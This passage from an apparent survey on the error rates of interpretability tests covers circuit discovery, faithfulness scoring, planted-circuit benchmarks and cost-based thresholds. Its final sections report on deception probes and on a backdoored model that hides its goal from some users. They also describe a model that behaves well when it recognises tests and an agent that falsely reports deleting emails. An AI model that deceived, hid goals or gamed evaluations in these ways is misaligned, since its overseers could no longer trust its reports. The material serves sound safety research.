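A stable result can still be wrong. In the two-pathway example, a method that breaks ties alphabetically returns {A} every time, so its Jaccard index is perfect. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a similar effect in transformers trained to predict steps in short formal proofs. Two versions of a model appeared to share most of their ten top-ranked attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties, but the overlap fell sharply with random tie-breaking.

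### Statements that depend on the analyst

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would draw the same conclusion from the same model. The EU AI Act, which requires providers to document the general logic of high-risk systems, motivated the question. Mahale studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification. He fixed the analysis plan in advance and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the ablation method, the measure of success and the random seed. Every option came from published software.

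Of 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Nine statements are possible. If N is the number of circuits and n_c the number that yield statement c, the flip rate is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)],

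which is the probability that two different combinations give different statements. It came to 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the total. The next, a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%.

Mahale calls a statement filable at tolerance α if its most common version holds in at least 1 − α of the combinations. The circuits failed even at a tolerance of 20%, which requires 80% of the combinations to agree. The vaguest statement in the study had only two possible versions, and it also failed because the more common one had a share of only 72.9%.

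No single choice explained the disagreement. Holding the measure of success constant reduced it most, but the flip rate was still 59.4%. Holding the random seed constant made almost no difference.

The size of the circuits explained much more. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and about 18% of pairs matched a 10-edge circuit with a 10,000-edge one. Such a pair has a Jaccard index of at most 0.001 even if the large circuit contains the small one, so the median overlap of 4% partly reflects size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits flipped 38.2% of the time under the same conditions, so the discovery methods find some real structure.

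Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. The smallest were right on only about 51% of examples, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. One measure of success rejected only 13 of 3,960 candidates, and the circuits it accepted made up about half of the final set. The flip rate therefore measures disagreement among analysts who use this software with a lenient threshold, not among circuits that pass a strict faithfulness test.

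### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

In a study of copying, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different structures can perform the same function. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, which had to continue "A B C D … A B C" with "D". Some circuits came from prompts made of common words and others from prompts made of rare words. The circuits' edges differed between the two groups, and the circuits from rare words tended to be larger.

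Edges found only with rare words helped with words of every frequency. If the models had separate mechanisms for rare and common words, those edges should have helped mainly with rare words. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the groups also indicated that they were interchangeable.

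Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method picks from a set of equally good subgraphs. The method removes edges one at a time, so small differences in the data can determine which of several redundant edges it keeps. A researcher who treated the extra edges as a special mechanism for rare words would accept a wrong explanation, although the shared core might be correct. The study did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

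Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right to test whether a shared mechanism could also explain the disagreement on the indirect object task. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale infers that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That is true of the circuits as they ran, but it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms. Circuits that perform at chance contain no working mechanism to compare. Two accurate circuits can also have a kappa near 0. If each is right on 95% of examples and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of examples, but their kappa is 0. The errors could come from what the ablation removed rather than from a difference in how the circuits solve the task.

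Separate mechanisms seem possible in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for several subgraphs that perform the same task, penalizing overlap between them. It found faithful subgraphs with few edges in common, and argues that they are active in normal operation and are not just backups. This is closer to the two-pathway example than to one core with interchangeable extras.

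So counting shared edges is too strict a way to decide whether two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares circuits using simplified descriptions of their representations. A more direct check is to compare what the explanations predict for the same intervention. If the predictions differ, at least one explanation is wrong, and a test that accepts both has produced a false positive, even if nobody knows which explanation is wrong. If the predictions never differ for any intervention, the difference between the explanations may not matter.

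By that standard, {A} and {B} are incompatible. Mahale's two most common statements may be compatible, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A mechanism that runs through many layers could look late in a small circuit that contains only its last steps, and early in a large one that also contains its earlier steps.

### Separating the candidates or reporting them all

Someone who believes that a network implements one particular algorithm should look for interventions for which the candidate explanations predict different results. If at least one candidate predicts every result correctly, adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends looking for such interventions mainly when a network has several sufficient pathways. For probes and other methods that only fit the activations, it recommends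 narrowing the class of allowed explanations.

It is hard to know which interventions to try. The two-pathway example has only two parts to set, but in a large model, a second pathway may matter only in certain contexts, and testing a broad set of interventions requires much more data. Even agreement on every intervention may not show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions while these locations remain undetermined.

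A pragmatist doesn't need a unique explanation, only one that is good enough for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only when the explanations agree on everything the user cares about. Neither {A} nor {B} is good enough for a user who wants to switch the behaviour off, because that requires removing both A and B.

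When several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* advises reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network, a researcher with only faithfulness scores would say that either A or B is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which the network uses. This is more informative than choosing one, and the next researcher can see what to test.

A list of 45,543 interpretations is too long to read, so large sets need a summary. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which works well when the circuits share a core but can fail when they don't. If a method returns {A} in half of its runs and {B} in the other half, neither part appears in most runs, so the summary omits both even though the network uses them.

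The realist answer seems better when someone will use the explanation to remove or control a behaviour, because the rejected candidates may describe pathways that still work. When no available intervention can distinguish the candidates, reporting all of them is the honest fallback.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers state what they assume when they move from a test result to a claim about causes. A paper would:

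1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. for each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would follow if the main assumptions failed.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit reproduces the behaviour. To conclude that the model uses only that circuit, we must also assume that no other pathway is sufficient. For {A}, this means assuming that B doesn't matter, and ablating A would immediately show that this is false.

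Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Six of the papers discussed some of the assumptions, and five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions. Lin and Liu report finding no such section in a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders in that audit worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as a partial disclosure (kappa = 0.26).

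The criticism is sometimes too harsh. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, but that concern appeared a year after the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had also examined one of the main assumptions in their completeness tests, though not under that name.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure can become a formality. A stated assumption can also be false. The fourth requirement, that researchers say what result would count against their explanation, is therefore the most useful.

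## Measuring a test's error rates on models with known mechanisms

A researcher who knows a model's mechanism can, in principle, easily measure a test's errors by submitting the correct explanation and many deliberately wrong ones, then counting how many of each the test accepts. For a method that searches for circuits, the researcher can count errors by edge. A reported edge outside the true circuit is a false positive, and a true edge that the method leaves out is a false negative. It is harder to obtain a model whose mechanism is known and which still resembles the models people want to explain.

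### Compiled and trained circuits

Tracr compiles programs written in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. It produced the transformer that reports the proportion of x's. Error rates on such models can be very low, as Miller and colleagues showed with circuit searches and Shi and colleagues showed with strict tests.

Compiled transformers are unusual, though. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero and that no two of its features share a direction. Their collection, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers that each learned a prescribed circuit by gradient descent. In 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and in the other it is a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

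Training starts from a list of which attention heads and MLPs should carry out which step of the program. It patches one of these components with its activation from another input, makes the same change in the program, and adjusts the transformer until the two outputs match. This alone can leave components with no assigned step affecting the output. Suppose one node of a three-node network is meant to compute 3*x* + 2, and the other two, which have no assigned step, add *x* and subtract *x*. The network gives the right answers, and its output still matches the program's after any patch to the first node, but patching either of the others changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the components with no assigned step and penalise any change in the output. In the 16 models of their main evaluation, patching a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of answers, and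 usually none.

### Correct circuits that fail

Gupta and colleagues ran each of the 16 planted circuits alone, replacing all other activations with their averages or with zeros. The circuits are correct, so every failure is a false negative. If passing required 90% accuracy, nine circuits would fail with averages and ten with zeros. At 80%, five would fail with averages and eight with zeros.

The worst result was for a model that outputs the proportion of x's. Its true circuit scored 0% with averages, when an output counted as wrong if it moved by 0.05 or more. Raising the tolerance to 0.25 increases the score to 84%, and raising it to 0.5 increases the score to 99%. But at a tolerance of 0.5, a circuit that always outputs one half would do about as well.

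True circuits did much better under resampling. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested ten planted circuits by replacing activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. Every circuit matched the full model on at least 97% of answers. These ten circuits come from a later batch of InterpBench models, and the replacement values may not explain the whole difference, because training for that batch patched about half of the components outside the circuit at once to discourage backups.

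Zero ablation also gives wrong results for single components. In a model that detects spam by looking for keywords, zeroing the components in the planted circuit changed none of the model's answers, while zeroing one outside it changed 10%. Interchange interventions correctly identified the circuit, since intervening on its components changed every answer and intervening on the others changed none.

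### Counting edges

Gupta and colleagues also scored five search methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, did significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. A randomly chosen score from ACDC's 16 scores is higher than one from plain edge attribution patching (EAP) about 91% of the time, and higher than one from EAP-IG about 56% of the time.

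AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many errors to expect in a single circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) counts these errors on 16 InterpBench models. EAP-IG included an average of 0.54 false edges per model and missed 1.65 true ones. CircuitLasso, the paper's own method, included fewer false edges (0.44) but missed more true ones (1.90). Missed edges made up 72–81% of all errors for the three methods tested. The false negative rate depends on the number of edges in the true circuit. Missing 1.65 edges is a rate of about 17% for a circuit of 10 edges and about 6% for one of 30.

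### What MIB measures without a known answer

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare search methods mainly on four pretrained language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. They define faithfulness as

*f* = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(N) − *m*(∅)],

where *m* is a logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. They calculate *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The area under the resulting curve rewards methods that find components which help with the task. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance, rewards matching the model, including the parts that hurt its performance. Neither area contains a false positive or false negative rate, because both measure behaviour.

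MIB includes one model with a planted indirect object circuit and reports AUROC for it. The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81. Patching every edge exactly scored 0.28, worse than guessing, although it had the best circuit-model distance of any method on the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Another method, information flow routes, scored 0.71 on the planted circuit, but its circuit-model distance on the same task in Llama-3.1 was worse than that of random circuits.

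These comparisons involve different models, so they don't prove that a method can succeed at matching behaviour but fail to find the right edges, or the reverse. Small differences in score are also weak evidence because there was only one planted circuit, and even random rankings scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

MIB's other half scores subspaces by interchange intervention accuracy and has the same limitation. One hypothesis it tests is that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry the one. A trained direction reached at most 66% accuracy in Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. These models may not use a carry variable, or the search may have missed it.

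### Whether a better score means a better circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score ranks the better of two equal-sized circuits higher. They used the ten planted circuits and four published ones, for the indirect object, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts using KL divergence, logit difference or probability difference, with the activations outside the circuit resampled, averaged or set to zero. To judge which circuit was better, they ran each one on 100 new prompts with resampled activations, three times each, and recorded how often it gave the full model's answer (or, for the greater-than task, a valid year). A score misranks a pair if it ranks the circuit that did worse on the new prompts higher.

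In one experiment, they edited the 14 circuits by replacing between one edge and 75% of the edges with others. In another, they ran each of four search methods 30 times on each task, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows results for the KL score, and its last two columns cover pairs of circuits from the same search method.

| Replacement values | Planted circuit against edited copy: misranked | Misranked by 5 points or more | Searched circuits in pretrained models: misranked | Misranked by 5 points or more |
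|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 2.8% | 0% | 18.0% | 0.7% |
| Averages | 4.7% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Zeros | 30.5% | 20.6% | 41.2% | 9.5% |

The planted circuits agree with their models at least 97% of the time, so no copy can beat one by 5 points. Every misranking of that size therefore ranks a clearly worse circuit above the true mechanism. This happened in none of the 1,769 comparisons with resampling, but 364 times with zeros.

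The paper's main result is that, with resampling, the worse circuit scores higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The median loss in these cases was only 0.67 percentage points, or two answers out of 300, so the choice of test prompts could easily decide which circuit ranks higher. Switching to logit difference or probability difference didn't help, with rates of 16.4% and 17.6%, respectively.

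Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside, and the unusual inputs may disrupt one circuit more than another. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's real signals around both circuits. In 96 of them, the score then ranked the better circuit higher, including on prompts that had not been used to choose the signals. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. However, the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which gave it many chances to reverse a close ranking. The 96 reversals are weaker evidence if the same search would often reverse correct rankings too.

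Using agreement as the measure favors scores based on resampling over scores based on zeros, because agreement is itself calculated by running circuits with resampled activations. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, and their data include examples. In nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model more often, on average, than the planted circuit (the known mechanism) did.

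How strongly a high score supports an explanation also depends on the task. In a model that reverses a sequence, swapping half of the circuit's edges cut its agreement with the model from 98% to 4%. Another model returns the last item of a list and fills the other positions with zeros. Circuits for that model still agreed with it 90% of the time after 75% of their edges were swapped, probably because eight of the nine outputs are always zero.

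### Positive and negative controls

When nobody knows a model's mechanism, researchers can still use controls to detect a bad test. A positive control is a case where the test must succeed, such as Bayat Makou and colleagues' small transformers with two separate rules. A negative control is a case where the explanation should fail, such as Makelov and colleagues' MLP with random weights.

A model's mistakes provide another control. MIB reports that GPT-2 Small's accuracy on its indirect object prompts is 92%, so a procedure that always named the indirect object would agree with the model on about 92% of prompts without reproducing any of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) recommends scoring circuits separately on the prompts the model gets wrong, where a circuit gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer.

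*When Circuits Are Too Broad* collects four checks under the name "mechanistic unit tests". For the indirect object circuit they could look like this:

- **Rewording.** Change details that shouldn't matter, for example by having John hand over a drink instead of giving milk. The circuit should still work.
- **Matched negatives.** Keep the sentence similar but remove what the circuit responds to, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave some milk to". No name repeats, so the heads that detect repetition should have nothing to report.
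- **Off-target damage.** Ablate the circuit and see whether unrelated abilities suffer.
- **Cheap baselines.** Ablate the same number of heads chosen by some simple rule. The circuit should have a larger effect on the task.

The proposal plots the effect on the task against the damage elsewhere as the intervention gets stronger. In a small pilot with distilgpt2, measuring only the intended effect could hide failures involving particular words or negation. The proposal doesn't measure how often the checks themselves are wrong, though they surely sometimes are. For example, a rewording can switch the model to another mechanism, so that a correct explanation of the first mechanism fails the check.

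Negative controls need enough repetitions too. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares selected attention heads with ten random sets from the same layers. In one model, the random sets lowered accuracy on the indirect object task by an average of 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. The paper reports that the selected heads had 34 times the effect, which implies a drop of about 17 points. That ratio is nearly meaningless because the random sets' average is so close to zero, and it is better to describe the drop as about three standard deviations. When the selected heads were mostly in the first layer, the random sets varied so much that the paper advises against relying on them.

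A failed candidate can make a study's successes more credible. Xu argues that four passes and one clear failure are better evidence than five passes, because the failure shows that the test can reject a candidate. Removing Xu's failed group had an effect 5.6 standard deviations from that of removing random sets, in the wrong direction, so low statistical power is unlikely to explain the failure.

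### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured off-target damage on a larger scale, with six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find the most important 10% of the model's units. The task's circuit consisted of the units that were in that 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

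A task's circuit is consistent if it contains most of the parts of the model that matter for a single example of the task. It is specific if ablating it hurts performance on its own task more than ablating the other tasks' circuits does.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's important units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

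A second method for ranking units gave a similar contrast, with 78.4% against 4.5% for consistency and 5.4 against 26.8 points for specificity.

For most tasks, ablating the circuit of heads and MLPs did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. The circuit for addition passes this test, but ablating another task's circuit would have harmed addition about as much, so a claim that the circuit is specific to addition would be a false positive. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Components that appeared in only one task's circuit were seldom specific to that task either. The exception was addition, where ablating these components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

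The neuron circuits have the opposite problem, because the task's circuit leaves out nearly everything that matters for any one example. The 3.9% figure is still above chance, since if every example picked 10% of the neurons at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of the lists. Ablating the circuit's few neurons also usually did a lot of harm. Features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

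Li and Subramani suggest that models may use the same general-purpose parts for many tasks. If so, a correct circuit could fail a specificity test, and the failure would be a false negative unless the explanation claimed that the parts were dedicated to the task. The search method is also a problem because, for heads and MLPs, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

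### Whether the planted mechanism is the only one

An error rate measured on a constructed model is only as reliable as the list of components the test is scored against. In one InterpBench model, which copies its input, at least one component of the planted circuit had no effect when patched. A test that correctly left out that component would be charged with a false negative.

Components outside the circuit can also matter. Training allows them to contribute a constant amount, which patching preserves and zeroing removes. In a model that tracks the balance of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical outside component changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but they also point to the general view that zero ablation is unreliable. Both explanations could be right. If a later step depends on the constant, the component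 matters to the computation even though it carries no information about the input.

Even the list of edges needs interpretation. InterpBench keeps all of a component's outgoing connections, so for one model Geng and colleagues had to expand 30 labelled edges to 587 before the circuit behaved as it does in InterpBench. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that keeping all of these connections is more permissive than keeping selected edges, because information can travel along edges that nobody selected. Méloux and colleagues showed with small networks that several explanations can pass the same tests, so a method that returns something other than the planted circuit hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

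### Whether the rates transfer to large models

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, since a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with a single task won't find it in a large one. This presumption is reasonable, but their results suggest that methods that depend on gradients may be an exception. Such methods, including plain EAP, did badly, possibly because training to 100% accuracy left these models with very small gradients. A large pretrained model may not have that problem.

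Success on constructed models is even less likely to carry over to pretrained ones. In the InterpBench version of the indirect object task, patching a planted component changed at least 48% of the answers, and patching any other changed at most 0.1%, so almost any cut-off would separate the two groups. In GPT-2 Small, the average effect was 2.8% for components in the published circuit and 0.9% for the rest, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. ACDC also tended to find circuits more easily in compiled models than in InterpBench's more realistic ones. Misranking was about twice as common in pretrained models as in InterpBench, although the tasks and candidates differed. Unless a method suffers from an artefact like the small gradients, its error rates are therefore probably lower on constructed models than on pretrained ones.

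Liu and Chen planted a mechanism inside a pretrained model, which keeps the rest of the network realistic. But this method measures a test's error rates only for the kinds of mechanism that someone thought to plant.

### The measured rates

The table collects the rates from this and earlier work. A dash means none of the studies discussed here measured the rate on a known mechanism. Limits that hold by design, such as a 5% significance level, don't count as measurements. The 90% pass mark in the first three rows is illustrative.

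| Test or method | Measured on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone keeps 90% accuracy, averages | Gupta and colleagues' planted circuits | – | 9 of 16 |
| Circuit alone keeps 90% accuracy, zeros | The same circuits | – | 10 of 16 |
| Circuit alone keeps 90% agreement, resampling | Geng and colleagues' ten planted circuits | – | 0 of 10 |
| Preferring the circuit with the better KL score | Planted circuits against edited copies | Clearly worse copy wins: 0 of 1,769 (resampling), 1 (averages), 364 (zeros) | The same cases, since the true circuit loses |
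| Causal scrubbing | A hand-built sum of four digits | 0 of 23 wrong orders, but purpose-built counterexamples pass | 0 of 1 |
| Independence and minimality tests | Two compiled circuits | – | 0 of 2 |
| Equivalence, sufficiency and partial necessity tests | – | – | – |
| Patching a trained direction | Liu and Chen's planted pathways, three visible types | 81–100% of successes for pronouns; at most 7% for verbs in GPT-2 Small | – |
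| Patching through a non-linear map | Sutter and colleagues' untrained models | Every model size | – |
| Normal-range check for hidden pathways | Liu and Chen's models | Misses 6–20% of visible types, at least 97% of unusual combinations | At most 0.8% of successes in standard patches |
| Removing the part that the next weights ignore | – | – | – |
| Comparison with randomised networks | – | – | – |
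| EAP-IG search for edges | 16 InterpBench models | 0.54 edges per model | 1.65 edges per model |
| Sparse autoencoder search for features | Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations | – | 57–93% of features |
| Unit tests, consistency and specificity | – | – | – |

The percentages for trained directions are shares of the successful patches, so they correspond to the 36% in Colquhoun's example rather than to a 5% false positive rate. They also depend on someone having planted a pathway to find.

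## Choosing error rates for safety uses

A test that accepts 5% of wrong explanations may be too lenient for certifying that a model is safe, and too strict for picking leads to investigate. Acceptable error rates depend on what someone will do with the explanation and how bad each mistake would be.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is correct, given all the evidence. Let C be the cost of accepting a wrong explanation and R the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C and rejecting has an expected cost of *p*R, so accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)C < *p*R, or

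*p* > C/(C + R).

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If accepting a wrong explanation costs 99 times as much, it is 99%.

To turn this into a requirement for a test, write π for the probability that the explanation is correct before the test and α for the test's false-positive rate. After a pass, the odds in favour of the explanation are π × power to (1 − π) × α. These odds have to exceed C to R, so

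α < power × [π/(1 − π)] × (R/C).

For a prior probability of 10% and a power of 80%, the limits are:

| Cost ratio C : R | Probability needed | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 | 99% | 0.09% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 36% |

The more likely a hypothesis is to be correct before the test, the higher the false-positive rate can be. For a hypothesis with a 50% chance of being correct, the 99:1 ratio allows a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

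The 0.09% limit is hard to meet. In a comparison with randomised networks, the trained network would have to beat at least 1,113 random copies. Adding copies or prompts also doesn't remove systematic errors. If 1% of wrong explanations pass because the patch uses a dormant pathway, a pass can't raise the probability that an explanation is correct above about 90%, however much data the researcher collects.

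Whether a stricter test is worth the loss of power also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, the test with a 1% false-positive rate accepted 36 fewer wrong explanations than the one at 5%, but rejected 20 more correct ones. If C is the harm from a spurious acceptance and R the harm from a wrongful rejection, the stricter test leads to less harm when 36C is more than 20R, or when C is more than about 0.56R. At a C:R ratio of 99:1, however, both tests lead to more harm than rejecting every candidate untested. In units of R, the harm from the stricter test's 9 spurious acceptances and 40 wrongful rejections is 9 × 99 + 40 = 931, while the harm from rejecting every candidate, including the 100 correct ones, is 100.

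### Who should set the threshold

In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we need much stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

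Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to others, because the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions in which mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose a researcher proposes that a certain circuit makes a model flatter its users. A probability of 20% is enough for a colleague choosing the next experiment to act on that claim, but it's too low for a developer to announce that removing the circuit has solved the problem.

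Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 90% has to accept that 90% is the right figure, which also requires sufficient evidence. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it.

In 2000, Heather Douglas applied the argument to an earlier stage of research, the classification of data. One of her examples was research on dioxin, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes false positives more likely and false negatives less likely. The choice affects every probability later calculated from the counts.

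Interpretability tests involve many judgment calls like those about the borderline slides. Whether an explanation passes can depend on whether researchers replace activations with zeros or averages, and on whether they measure flipped answers or logit differences. Jeffrey's proposal also requires error rates that nobody has measured for most tests, so a reported probability would often be little more than a guess. It still seems better for researchers to publish scores, results under other reasonable settings and any known error rates than to publish only a verdict, because users can then apply their own thresholds. Douglas is right that this doesn't make the earlier choices neutral, which is a reason to state them. Mahale's tolerance for filing a statement is one such choice, although it limits disagreement between analyses, not the probability of error.

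### Assurance that a mechanism is absent

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its operators. Accepting this claim when it is false could be very harmful, and the evidence for it is usually a search that found nothing. Such a search supports the claim only to the extent that it would have found the mechanism if there were one.

Let *s* be the power of the search, and suppose that the mechanism exists with a prior probability of 10% and that the search never reports one that isn't there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists is

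0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9].

If a search finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is present falls from 10% to 7.2% when the search has 30% power, to 2.2% at 80% power, and to 0.1% at 99% power. If missing the mechanism is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer needs a power of about 91% before accepting that the mechanism is absent. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the developer needs 99.1%.

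One way to measure a search's power is to plant mechanisms and count how many it finds. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 91%, the search has to find all of 32 planted mechanisms. To show at least 99.1%, it has to find all of 332. Either estimate applies only to mechanisms like the planted ones.

Power can also change greatly with context. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes on a model with a planted goal. If the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider and denies having this goal. For users on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. With a threshold that gave 2% false alarms, the probe detected 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. If a denial was initially thought 10%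 likely to be false and the probe didn't flag it, that probability would fall to 0.7% for an enterprise customer and stay at 10% for a free user.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" it has a hidden goal. Their probes are designed to detect statements the model believes to be false, so by that definition the lack of a detection may be correct. It would still mislead an auditor who tested only the free tier and wanted to know whether the model had a hidden goal.

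Behavioural tests have the same weakness, and interpretability can sometimes expose it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a case in which Anthropic's existing alignment tests measured a misalignment rate of 0% for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The original tests detected no misalignment partly because they had little power against a model that could recognise them.

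In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that the field can provide high assurance. Current tools leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and a researcher who finds no deception circuit can't tell whether there was none or the search missed it. Nanda used to think that only interpretability could show that a model is trustworthy, because a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard of rigour that interpretability doesn't meet either. As a rough threshold for high reliability, Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and expects neither interpretability nor behavioural tests to reach it for systems much more intelligent than people.

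A commenter on the post suggested that researchers could avoid having to prove a negative if they understood 99.9% of a model, because they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hiding in the rest. Nanda replied that the supposedly understood part could itself carry hidden information, for example in the exact values of a sparse autoencoder's entries or in entries that don't quite match their labels. Another commenter thought existing explanations account for only 20–50% of the small parts of models they address.

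Nanda's forecast is tentative and allows for a change in how developers train models and for breakthroughs by automated researchers. Nanda's doubt is also limited to ruling out misalignment. In a line quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". That is right as long as nobody knows the power of the search. If the power were known to be 99%, a failure to find anything would be strong evidence that there was nothing to find, but it may be impossible to establish such a figure for mechanisms that nobody has seen before.

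### Detectors

A detector reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm at signs of a problem such as deception. The cost rule still applies to its two kinds of error, with C as the cost of a false alarm and R as the cost of a missed detection.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. It detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces this probe and sets the threshold on 1,000 harmless samples. About ten of these samples exceed a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, so the true rate on such text could be roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. A threshold set for a 0.1% rate would depend on a single sample.

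Detection is less reliable when the deception occurs during a long task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with tool failures, conflicting instructions and other obstacles. A language model then judged whether the agents' reports to the user matched what they had done. One agent ran out of queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails.

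The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which sounds nearly perfect. The share of deceptive runs it detected depended heavily on the threshold:

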